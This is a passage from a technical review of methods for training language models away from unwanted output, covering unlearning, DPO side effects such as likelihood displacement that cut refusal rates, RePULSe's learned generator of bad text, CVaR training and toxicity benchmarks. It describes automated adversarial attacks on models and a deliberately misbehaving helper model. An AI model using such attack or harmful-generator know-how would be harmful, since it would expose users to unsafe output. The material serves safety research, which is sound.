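Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple logistic model, that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They also compared the methods on TOFU, a benchmark for making a model forget. Llama-2-7B-chat first learned about 200 invented authors and was then trained to forget some of them. It passed if a statistical test found no clear difference between its answers and those of a model that had never learned about the authors to be forgotten.

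With gradient ascent, the model soon lost its general ability and wrote gibberish. When it had to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting was best after six steps and then quickly got worse. A developer would have had to stop at the right step, which varied unpredictably from case to case. When the model had to forget 10%, the only method that passed and kept most of the model's ability was NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors.

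The combined method produced fluent answers with false facts about the forgotten authors. That counts as success on TOFU, since a model that had never learned about them would also have to guess. But confident falsehoods about real people would be unwanted output, so these results are stronger evidence that the method avoids collapse than that it produces safe behaviour.

### Where the removed probability goes

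Suppose that after "My neighbour is" the next token is "kind" with probability 0.6, "tall" with 0.3 and "stupid" with 0.1. One gradient-ascent step of size 1 on the logits to make "stupid" less likely lowers its logit by 0.9 and raises every other token's logit by that token's probability. The logit for "kind" therefore rises by 0.6 and the logit for "tall" by 0.3. After softmax, the probabilities are 0.71 for "kind", 0.26 for "tall" and 0.03 for "stupid".

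The harmless word "tall" has also lost probability, whereas a hard ban on "stupid" would have raised the probability of "tall" to 0.33. The logit of "tall" went up, but the logit of "kind" went up by twice as much. In this step, only tokens with a probability above about 0.43 gain probability. Ren calls this the squeezing effect, and proves in a simplified model that the most likely token other than the penalized one always gains. Raising the largest logit increases the softmax denominator the most, so it is the most efficient indirect way to lower the bad token's probability.

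Squeezing gets worse as the bad token gets rarer. Suppose "stupid" has a probability of only 0.001, with "kind" at 0.666 and "tall" at 0.333. The same step raises "kind" to 0.736 and lowers "tall" to 0.264 and "stupid" to 0.0002, so "tall" loses nearly 90 times as much probability as "stupid" does. Unlikelihood training moves the logits in the same direction, but its step here is about a thousandth as long, so it avoids the damage to "tall" but leaves the probability of "stupid" almost unchanged.

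Pairing can cancel the effect, but only where both answers share the same preceding text. If "tall" is the preferred token and "stupid" the rejected one in a DPO pair at this point, the logit of "tall" goes up by 1, that of "stupid" goes down by 1, and that of "kind" doesn't move. Once the answers diverge, training lowers the logit of each token in the bad answer without raising that of a good token in the same context. In a bad answer of 100 tokens, training can therefore shift probability at nearly every position toward whatever token the model already favoured there.

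Ren tested this accumulation with a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. The training sequences were random, so they contained no pattern to learn. Raising the probability of some sequences made the model's predictions flatter, but raising some and lowering equally many others made the predictions noticeably more peaked.

Ren found the same pattern in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO on fixed pairs, the good answers, the bad answers and even strings of random words eventually became less likely. The model instead gave more probability to the string made up of its most likely token at each position of the good answer. This string need not be a sensible sentence. Ren suggests that this is why models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase after DPO.

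Ren proposes first finetuning the model on both the good and the bad answers, so that the bad ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins. After four passes through the data with DPO, this model's answers beat those of a model with ordinary training in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Before DPO, both figures were 47%. The method suits pairs in which the worse answer is still reasonable. If the bad answers are threats or weapon recipes, the method first teaches the model to produce them, a risk that Ren acknowledges.

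A weaker push on the bad answer is safer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", bad answers that the model can already tell apart from good ones. DPO often does not reduce the weight of these pairs enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that weakening the push on the bad answer markedly reduces squeezing.

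### When the preferred answer loses too

The DPO loss can improve while the good answer becomes less likely. Suppose the good and bad answers both start with a probability of 0.3, and training lowers them to 0.03 and 0.0003. The ratio of good to bad has risen from 1 to 100, as intended, but 57% of the total probability has moved to other answers, which the loss does not measure. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this fall in the good answer's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

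They produced it in about the simplest setting possible, with one prompt and answers of one token. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After some ordinary finetuning on the preferred token, they trained each model with DPO on a single pair. These are averages over ten prompts, taken where the preferred token had fallen furthest:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
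|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, in other spellings |

The last case is harmless because the probability moved to another form of the same answer. In the other three, much of the probability moved to answers that contradict the preferred one.

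This happens because training changes the hidden state h, which affects every logit, since the logits are Wh. If training could adjust each logit separately, the preferred token's logit would simply rise. A DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred token's row of W minus the rejected token's row. For example, suppose each row is a single number, 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To prefer "No" to "Never", the step moves h by −1 − (−2) = 1. This changes the logit of "Never" by −2, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Yes" by +1. If "No" started with probability 0.85, "Never" with 0.05 and "Yes" with 0.10, the new probabilities are 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. The step has made "Never" less likely, but it has also made "No" less likely and "Yes" more likely.

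Razin and colleagues then showed that training a model to refuse can make it refuse less. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from the model and labeled one as preferred. They preferred refusals to compliant answers, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

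To find the pairs responsible, they add up the hidden states over all the tokens of each answer. With H(g) and H(b) for these sums, a pair's similarity score is

H(g) · H(b) − H(g) · H(g)

A high score predicts that the good answer will lose probability. On a general preference dataset, good answers lost more probability in groups of 512 pairs with higher scores, while the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other was not a useful predictor of this loss. In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score highest. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding ordinary training on the good answers also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

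Pairing therefore helps most when the two answers differ in the behavior the developer wants to change, such as a refusal and a harmful answer. Ranking two polite replies does little to reduce insults and may do some harm. Useful pairs are harder to collect when the model rarely misbehaves, because most pairs of samples contain two acceptable answers.

### The two sides over a whole training run

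Ren's squeezing result describes one training step at a time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, argue that such an account can mislead when a method combines good and bad examples over thousands of steps. They took the finished model's answers to held-out prompts. For each earlier version of the model they examined, they calculated whether a small training step on only the good examples, or only the bad ones, would make those answers more likely.

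With NPO, which uses only bad examples, the training steps moved the model toward its final answers throughout. With DPO, most of the movement toward the final answers came from the good examples when the prompts were from the training dataset. For prompts from a different dataset, the good examples moved the model toward its final answers early in training and the bad ones moved it away, but later this reversed. Removing whichever examples were moving the model away made the final answers worse, so those examples apparently helped by restraining the change.

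In PPO and GRPO, the bad samples pushed against the model's movement toward its final answers throughout training, which may help it keep exploring. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the good examples to the bad ones, and it won more comparisons than standard DPO on every model they tested. These comparisons measured general helpfulness. The results suggest that bad examples can affect answers to unfamiliar prompts, but not that they make rare harmful answers less common.

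### How much near misses teach

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) measures the contribution of bad examples separately from good ones. Its model, Likra, consists of two finetuned versions of one base model, one trained on correct answers to questions and the other on wrong answers. To choose among the options in a multiple-choice test, Likra subtracts the second version's log-probability for each option from the first version's.

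On a test of school science questions, the base model Mistral-7B scored 60.0%. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding the model trained on wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Most of the improvement came suddenly, as the number of wrong answers grew from 64 to 256. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Using the base model in place of the model trained on correct answers worked nearly as well.

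The most useful wrong answers were near misses, such as "salt water" for a question about which substance is a compound. Training on wrong answers from an unrelated test still brought the score to about 70%. Training on correct answers hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, whereas the model trained on wrong answers distinguished sharply between correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

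Hamdan and Yuret conclude that training on a few hundred wrong answers brings out knowledge the base model already had, because so few examples can hardly teach it much science. But the second model may have partly learned how test writers phrase wrong options, since the training and test questions came from the same benchmark.

Near misses helped Likra, whereas similar pairs did damage in the experiments of Razin and colleagues, probably because the methods use them differently. Likra raises the probability of wrong answers in a separate model, much like the anti-expert in DExperts, and subtracts only at the end. No step pushes the answering model away from anything, so displacement can't occur. Likra's results are therefore not evidence that finetuning a single model against near misses would work equally well. Hamdan and Yuret tested Likra only on choosing between given answers, because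 it can't easily generate text.

### Penalizing only the tokens at fault

A bad text consists mostly of ordinary words, and pushing all of them down damages the model's command of language. In September 2026, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, proposed a way to select the tokens at fault, which they applied to mathematical reasoning. The model first solves a problem and then writes an instruction designed to provoke mistakes, such as a description of a careless student. Two frozen copies of the original model then compute the probability of each token in the solution, one with the instruction and one without it. If these probabilities are p_neg and p_ref, the token's gate is

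G = max(0, p_neg − p_ref)

Only tokens that the bad instruction makes more likely get a penalty. With p for the token's probability under the model in training, the penalty is

G / (2 − p)

which never exceeds G. Plain unlikelihood with the same gate, −G × log(1 − p), grows without limit as p approaches 1. Its push on the logit is G × p, largest for tokens the model is almost certain of, which are often punctuation. The bounded penalty has a push of

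G × p(1 − p) / (2 − p)²

which peaks when p is two thirds and vanishes at both ends.

Suppose a comma has probability 0.98 and the word "obviously" has probability 0.10. Unlikelihood without a gate would push the comma's logit down about ten times as hard as that of "obviously". If the careless instruction raises these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.50, the gates are 0.01 and 0.40, and the pushes are about 0.0002 and 0.01. The push on "obviously" is then about 50 times as strong as the push on the comma.

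The full loss also includes a small KL term that keeps the model near the original. Without it, training collapsed midway. The method raised average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. The 4-billion-parameter model also used words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", about twice as often as before.

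It is less clear that the gate finds real flaws in reasoning. Replacing the tailored instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage worked almost as well, so part of the gain may come from something more general than avoiding careless steps. A developer could try the same gate with an instruction to be rude, but Pei and colleagues did not test harmful text. The gate's effect also vanishes for improbable tokens, so, like unlikelihood training, it suits common faults better than rare ones.

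### Failures that no example covers

A DPO loss evaluates only the answers in its dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss therefore has many equally good solutions. Suppose the data contain a polite answer and an insult but no threat. A model that gives the polite answer, the insult and a threat probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.45, 0.01 and 0.54, because the polite answer is 45 times as likely as the insult in both. KL-regularized reinforcement learning would distinguish the two models, since it evaluates whatever the model writes.

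Kim and colleagues show that a DPO step leaves answers outside the dataset unchanged in an idealized analysis, which assumes that training on one answer has no side effects on others. Real networks do have such side effects. After one step on a single pair, the good answer became more likely, the bad one became less likely, and most others hardly changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the good one also became more likely. With many pairs, the side effects interfered with one another, and many of the good answers became less likely.

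A new insult that resembles the examples may therefore become less likely along with them, though likelihood displacement shows that training can also make other unwanted text more likely. Kim and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of training with newly generated answers. This should also reduce squeezing, because the model is still fairly likely to write those answers ("Finetuning with a learned search for bad outputs").

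Ordinary sampling turns up few examples of rare failures. Training against those examples can make them very improbable, but it lowers the probability of other failures only as far as the model generalizes from the examples.

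## Finetuning with a learned search for bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning penalizes only the bad texts that the model happens to write, so progress slows as those texts become rarer. To counter this, a developer can train a second model to find bad texts that the first model is still likely to write, then directly lower the first model's probability of writing them.

### Why ordinary training slows down

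A model with only two possible outputs, one good and one bad, illustrates the slowdown. Let z_g and z_b be their logits and ε the probability of the bad output. The reward is 1 for the good output and 0 for the bad one, so the average reward is 1 − ε. Its gradient is ε(1 − ε) with respect to z_g and −ε(1 − ε) with respect to z_b. If training follows this gradient smoothly, the difference z_b − z_g falls at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε). Under softmax, a small change in that difference changes ε by ε(1 − ε) times as much, so

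dε/dt = −2ε²(1 − ε)² ≈ −2ε² when ε is small

The solution is approximately ε₀/(1 + 2ε₀t), where ε₀ is the starting value, so ε eventually falls like 1/t. The rate of decrease is roughly proportional to ε². One factor of ε comes from how rarely the model writes the bad output. The other comes from softmax, because a given change in the logits changes a small probability by only a small amount.

Now suppose that every training step includes the bad output, however rare it has become, and lowers its log-probability with strength α. The gradient of log ε is 1 − ε with respect to z_b and −(1 − ε) with respect to z_g. The difference in logits therefore falls at a rate of 2α(1 − ε), which gives

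dε/dt = −2αε(1 − ε)² ≈ −2αε

This is exponential decay, with ε ≈ ε₀ × exp(−2αt). The direct push becomes stronger than the reward gradient once ε is below α. Starting from ε = 0.01, the approximate times are:

| Bad output's probability falls to | Reward gradient alone | Direct push alone, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 450 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 23 |
| 0.00001 | 50,000 | 35 |
| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 46 |

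*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the 1/t rate holds for any finite number of options when training follows the exact gradient, and that it can be improved only by a constant factor. The paper also proves that adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, makes convergence exponential, but training then converges to a target that still gives the bad options some probability. A KL penalty with weight λ has a similar effect in the two-output example. The model approaches its target exponentially at a rate of about 2λε*, where ε* is the bad output's probability under the target. If ε* is one in a million, even exponential convergence at this rate is extremely slow.

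Real training estimates the gradient from samples instead of computing it exactly. With 250 samples per step, a one-in-a-million failure turns up about once in 4,000 steps. But a real network may generalize from common insults to rare ones. The two-output model includes neither effect, so it can't predict real training times.

### How RePULSe works

RePULSe, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, adds a direct push of this kind to ordinary reinforcement learning. (The name stands for "Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences".) It takes the bad texts from the distribution

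σ⁻(s) = pθ(s) × exp(−βr(s)) / Z⁻

σ⁻ is the usual target with the sign of the reward reversed and the current model pθ in place of the base model. β controls how strongly σ⁻ is weighted towards low-reward texts, and the developer sets it separately from the weight of the KL penalty. A text has a high probability under σ⁻ if it is bad and pθ is still fairly likely to write it.

The search has to follow pθ because the remaining failures change during training. Suppose the base model writes an insult once in 100 answers and a threat once in 10,000, and both have the same reward. Training then cuts insults to one in a million answers but leaves the rate of threats unchanged. A distribution built on the base model would still contain 100 insults for every threat, so most of the effort would go into insults, which the model has almost stopped writing. A distribution built on pθ would contain 100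 threats for every insult.

#### Training the second model

Sampling from σ⁻ exactly is impractical, so a second language model, q, learns to approximate it. Penalized reinforcement learning with the reward reversed would minimize D(q‖σ⁻), but this divergence is mode-seeking, so q might produce only a single stock insult. Finetuning would then not directly reduce the probability of the kinds of bad text that q never writes. Zhao and colleagues therefore minimize the mass-covering divergence, D(σ⁻‖q).

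They do this with contrastive twist learning, in a version where q itself defines the lookahead function:

log ψ(x, v) = log q(v | x) − log pθ(v | x)

This lets q write bad text without a second network running beside it. The resulting gradient for contrastive twist learning is, on average, the same as that of the distributional policy gradient, but the two methods differ on small samples. If all of q's answers to a prompt are identical, the distributional policy gradient makes that answer even more likely, and q can get stuck on it. In contrastive twist learning, the two terms of the gradient cancel and q doesn't change. The methods did about equally well in a toy experiment, but contrastive twist learning did better in a larger one.

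Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence that wide coverage helps. They finetuned models against unsafe answers collected in three ways, then retested them with harmful requests. The attacks still succeeded 24% of the time after training on a deliberately varied collection, compared with 36% for ordinary random samples and 41% for samples from diverse beam search, an older method for getting varied text. But the varied collection also generally contained more unsafe answers, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

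#### The update

At each step, q writes several answers to each prompt. The program uses them to train q, then gives each one an importance weight, pθ(s) × exp(−βr(s)) / q(s), and divides the weights by their total. Suppose β = 2 and q writes these four answers:

| Answer | Reward | Probability under pθ | Probability under q | Importance weight | Share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | −6 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 32.6 | 52% |
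| Crude insult | −5 | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 22.0 | 36% |
| Mild insult | −4 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 7.5 | 12% |
| Polite reply | 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02% |

The polite reply, which q wrote by mistake, gets almost none of the push. Meanwhile pθ writes its own answers for the ordinary reward term. The two parts combine into one update:

change in θ = step size × ( E[(r(s) − b) × ∇log pθ(s)] − α × E⁻[∇log pθ(s)] )

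Here b is a baseline, and E⁻ is the average over σ⁻, estimated with the weighted texts from q. The first term is the usual REINFORCE update. The second has a minus sign, so it lowers the probability of texts from σ⁻. (Zhao and colleagues print the general and the specific form of this gradient with opposite overall signs but call both the negative gradient. Only the signs used here have the intended effect.)

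The shares always add up to one, so the total push stays at α however rare bad texts become. This constant push produced the exponential decay in the two-output example, but it also means that the side effects of gradient ascent remain a risk. In the experiments, values of α between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values hurt the model's average performance too much, and lower ones did little to reduce bad outputs.

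Zhao and colleagues first applied REINFORCE to texts from σ⁻, with their average reward as the baseline. This worked badly because it made bad texts more likely if their reward was above that average. In the table, the weighted average reward is about −5.4, so both insults would have become more likely. Restricting σ⁻ to texts with rewards below a threshold performed worse. If none of q's answers fall below the threshold, q has no examples to train on.

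### The two-token experiment

The toy experiment used DistilGPT2 with the prompt "This man is a", a toxicity classifier's score for non-toxic text as the reward, and a list of bad words with 19 tokens. With REINFORCE and PPO, the exact probability of bad outputs fell quickly at first and then hardly changed. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower. The average reward was nearly the same for all the methods.

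The equal rewards don't reflect how odd the text had become. This training used no KL penalty, and the model's typical answers were "member member" and "contributor contributor". With a very strong penalty (a weight of 10), the answers included "good man" and "college professor". With this penalty, RePULSe still made bad outputs less likely than REINFORCE with a transformed reward did, at a similar average return (the reward minus the KL penalty).

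The search also used a classifier to identify bad text, whereas the evaluation used a list of words. Near the end of training without the penalty, q often produced a vulgar word that the classifier rated as toxic but that was not on the list. The low measured probability therefore applies only to the listed words, not to all text the classifier rates as toxic.

### Two larger experiments

Zhao and colleagues then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, a mixture of ordinary requests and ones meant to provoke harmful answers.

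| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward threshold for a bad answer | −5 | −7 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training runs (random seeds) per setting | 10 | 5 |
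| New prompts in the test | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Answers per test prompt | 5 | 4 |

RePULSe draws samples from both q and pθ at every step, so a step takes about twice as long as in ordinary reinforcement learning. For a fair comparison, every method used the same total number of samples. RePULSe therefore went through the prompts twice and the other methods four times, so RePULSe updated pθ half as many times as they did.

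Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, REINFORCE with transformed rewards, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad texts from pθ instead of q. They tried various settings for each method and plotted the average return against the share of bad answers. In both experiments, RePULSe gave the best trade-off where bad answers were rarest. Its lead was larger when all the methods got the same number of updates to pθ. The version without q uses the same kind of update but did worse, so the learned search itself must account for part of the improvement.

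Some trade-off is unavoidable with a KL penalty, because a model that writes fewer bad texts than the target σ does must have a lower return. RePULSe can reduce this trade-off but can't remove it.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured the average return of the worst answers instead of counting bad ones. They used the worst 0.01% for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one, which is only 5 and 30 answers per training run, respectively. With 10,000 to 50,000 answers per run, their test can detect differences in failures that happen once in a few thousand answers, but not in one-in-a-million failures.

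In examples from the smaller model, q tended to comply with harmful requests and to answer ordinary questions with nonsense, such as muddled instructions for using a plunger. The low rewards therefore captured incompetence as well as harm, and part of the direct push went into making the model less incompetent. The trained pθ often responded to harmful requests with a stock phrase about being a neutral AI, and it still answered the ordinary questions.

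#### Answers to adversarial prompts

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models against prompts optimized to provoke a bad answer. They chose ten harmful requests that were not in the training data, used an automated attack to add text to each one, and sampled 1,000 answers per request. An attack succeeded if any of the answers scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate. For the larger model, the improvement came at higher values of α.

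This is a strict test, since a model that gives a bad answer only 0.07% of the time fails it about half the time. But the test uses ten requests, so the success rate in a single run can change only in steps of ten percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also picked the requests by hand, so the result suggests a benefit but is weak evidence of how large it would be on other requests.

### Training on the worst outcomes

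Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is an older way to focus training on failures. Instead of the average reward over all texts, it uses the average over the worst share τ of them:

CVaR = E[ r(s) | r(s) ≤ q_τ ]

where q_τ is the reward that a share τ of the texts don't exceed. Suppose one model earns a reward of 1 in 99 answers out of 100 and −10 in the other, and a second model always earns 0.8. The first has the higher average, 0.89, but at τ = 0.01 its CVaR is −10, compared with 0.8 for the second.

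In the two-output example, CVaR is 1 − ε/τ when ε is smaller than τ. Its gradient is 1/τ times that of the average reward, so dε/dt is about −2ε²/τ. With τ = 0.1, the bad output's probability falls ten times as fast as in ordinary training, but still only in proportion to 1/t. When ε is larger than τ, the worst share consists entirely of bad outputs, so CVaR stays at 0 as ε changes and provides no training signal.

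Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, deal with this missing signal by gradually focusing training on failures. They start from a model finetuned on good text and at first train on every sample in each batch, using PPO with a KL penalty. They then drop more and more of the best samples until only the worst fraction remains. This doesn't require a second model, but it wastes samples, since training on the worst 1% means discarding the other 99%.

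They tested the method on GPT-2, which had to continue negative film reviews positively and toxic comments politely. These are the average scores on the hardest prompts, where higher is better:

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Training on the worst share | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

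The gain on film reviews is uncertain, because the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51. The gains on the other two tasks were several times larger than their standard deviations. Perplexity on good reviews rose from 44.3 to 47.4, a small loss of fluency. With the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the new method also did better in one training run on film reviews, scoring −1.11 against −1.51.

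The batches mix different prompts, so the worst samples come largely from the most difficult ones. The test also measures performance on hard prompts. The results therefore show that the method helps where failure is common, but they provide little evidence about rare failures after ordinary prompts. Zhao and colleagues see the method as a variant of their baseline that draws bad texts from pθ, but they did not compare it directly with RePULSe.

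#### An adjustable level of caution

In September 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, turned τ into a setting that a user can change after training. They calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and use another formula for it:

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/τ) × E[max(η − r(s), 0)] }

The best η is the reward that separates the worst share of outputs from the rest, and a small network learns to predict it from the prompt and τ. The language model has five sets of adjustments to its weights, which it mixes in proportions that depend on τ. In the experiments, a model with 70 million parameters was trained at values of τ from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at values in between. The safety scores are another model's harmfulness ratings with the sign reversed, and the review scores are the probability of a positive tone.

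| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| On the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| On the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| At the level tested | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model came close to separate models trained for each level. On the safety task, though, a model trained only on the worst 10% did almost as well at both levels, so being able to adjust the level added little. The film-review results suggest a real trade-off, but their standard deviations are about 0.2.

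Even the most cautious level covers the worst tenth of the answers. If one answer in a million is harmful, almost all of that tenth is harmless. To focus on the worst millionth, the program would have to draw about a million samples per prompt to find one example.

### Transforming the reward

A developer can also penalize bad texts more heavily by transforming the reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that any transformation that keeps the order of the rewards still steers the model toward the texts people prefer. Zhao and colleagues used the transformed reward r − α × exp(−βr) for comparison, where r is the original reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a reward of 5 becomes 4.9, while −5 becomes −17.2 and −7 becomes −40.1. The gap between the two bad texts grows from 2 points to about 23, and good texts are hardly affected.

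This baseline is closely related to RePULSe. An average over σ⁻ equals an average over pθ in which each text has the weight exp(−βr(s))/Z⁻. Substituting this into the RePULSe update gives

E[ ( r(s) − (α/Z⁻) × exp(−βr(s)) − b ) × ∇log pθ(s) ]

On average, then, RePULSe is reinforcement learning with a transformed reward that includes a factor of 1/Z⁻, which the baseline's reward lacks. In the two-output example, suppose σ⁻ contains only the bad output, so that Z⁻ = ε. Subtracting a fixed penalty c from the bad output's reward gives dε/dt ≈ −2(1 + c)ε², so ε falls faster but still decays as 1/t. Subtracting α/ε instead adds the term −2αε, which makes ε decay exponentially.

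A developer could in theory get this effect without q by making the penalty grow as bad texts become rarer, but most batches from pθ would contain no bad text, and the occasional bad one would cause a huge, erratic update. Dividing the weights by their total, as the version of RePULSe without q does, prevents such updates. But if a batch contains only acceptable answers, most of the penalty then falls on the lowest-scoring one, even if nothing is wrong with it.

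Transforming rewards also helps when combining goals. Suppose one answer scores 4.6 for helpfulness and −4.6 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 for both. Both pairs of raw scores add up to 0, so great helpfulness makes up for serious harm. The transformation treats each score as the log-odds that the answer is good in that respect and replaces it with the logarithm of the probability. The sums become −4.6 and −1.4, so the second answer ranks higher. *Transforming and Combining Rewards* describes such a sum as a logical AND, because an answer must be good in every respect to score well.

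### When the search may fail

RePULSe's results depend partly on how close the models were to convergence. Doubling the other methods' training from two passes to four improved them only modestly, so RePULSe lost little by making half as many updates. With weaker KL penalties, the models took longer to converge. RePULSe could still beat the other methods when each had two passes, but it fell far behind when they had four. Zhao and colleagues expect that RePULSe would win after enough training, but they lacked the computing power to check.

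The strong penalties also limit what ordinary training could achieve. With a weight of 2, as for the larger model, a 10-point gap in reward changes the ratio between two texts' probabilities under σ by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The target σ therefore keeps a noticeable share of bad texts, which leaves more room for a method that pushes that share lower. The strong penalties also keep pθ varied, which helps q find different kinds of failure.

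Bad outputs may be harder to find in a larger, better-trained model because it starts with fewer of them. At first q produces much the same text as pθ, and if almost none of it is bad, q has little to learn from. Graded rewards help because q can start with slightly worse answers and gradually move to much worse ones. But this gradual path may not exist for failures that look nothing like mediocre answers.

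Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that contrastive twist learning needs examples of the event when the test for it returns only yes or no. They instead train a copy of the model with a differentiable score, which gives a direction for changing the weights even if no sample contains the event. The method worked for events as rare as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. It could in principle supply the bad texts for finetuning, but Yang and colleagues used it only to estimate probabilities. The method also needs a suitable score for each kind of event, which is easier to design for a particular word than for dangerous advice. Angell and colleagues create unsafe versions of a model without training, by shifting its hidden states, but they too use these versions for measurement.

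*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead finetunes a model so that developers can forecast the severity of its worst failures, which are too rare to sample, from milder ones. Before this finetuning, forecasts underestimated the highest risk score on toxic prompts for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. A reliable forecast would help a developer decide whether to release a model, although a more predictable model is not necessarily safer.

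### Keeping a model trained to misbehave

RePULSe requires the developer to build a model, q, for writing bad text. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable q could do serious harm if someone released, stole or misused it. They consider the risk small in their experiments because the models are weak. They add that reinforcement learning with a reversed reward can produce a similar model, so the method creates few new dangers.

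That argument applies only to people who already have a capable model's weights and the means to train it. A stolen q would save everyone else the work of getting and training a model. As pθ improves, q generally writes fewer bad texts too, but earlier saved copies of q remain as harmful as before. Only pθ answers users, so the developer can delete every copy of q once training ends. Finetuning the next model will then require a new q.

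## Toxicity benchmarks, their results and their flaws

Researchers have used one benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, and one scorer, the Perspective API, to compare most methods for avoiding toxic text. The scorer has changed since 2020, often without notice, and some published tables mix scores from older and newer versions.

### How the benchmark works

Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of its scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic and 77,000 are not.

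Even the harmless prompts are not typical of harmless text. Half of the full sentences scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but only 22% of the prompts did, so more than a third of the harmless prompts must be the openings of toxic sentences. Models probably write toxic text more often after these openings than in everyday use.

For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores each one. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the average maximum toxicity is 0.5 and the toxicity probability is 33%. For the five models that Gehman and colleagues tested in 2020, the toxicity probability on harmless prompts ranged from 44%, for a model set to imitate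 Wikipedia, to 60%.

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts with the same two measures and added two checks on text quality. One is the perplexity of the continuations under GPT-2 XL, a larger model than the one they were steering. The other is the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n words) in a prompt's continuations, divided by the total number of words. For example, if the only two continuations are "was very kind" and "was very rude", their six words include four different words and three different pairs, so the scores are 0.67 for single words and 0.5 for pairs. This measure detects repetition among the continuations of one prompt but not across prompts, so a model could score well by writing the same 25 varied continuations for every prompt.

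### At least one of 25

If every continuation has the same independent chance p of being toxic, the toxicity probability is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵.

| Share of texts that are toxic | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 99.6% |

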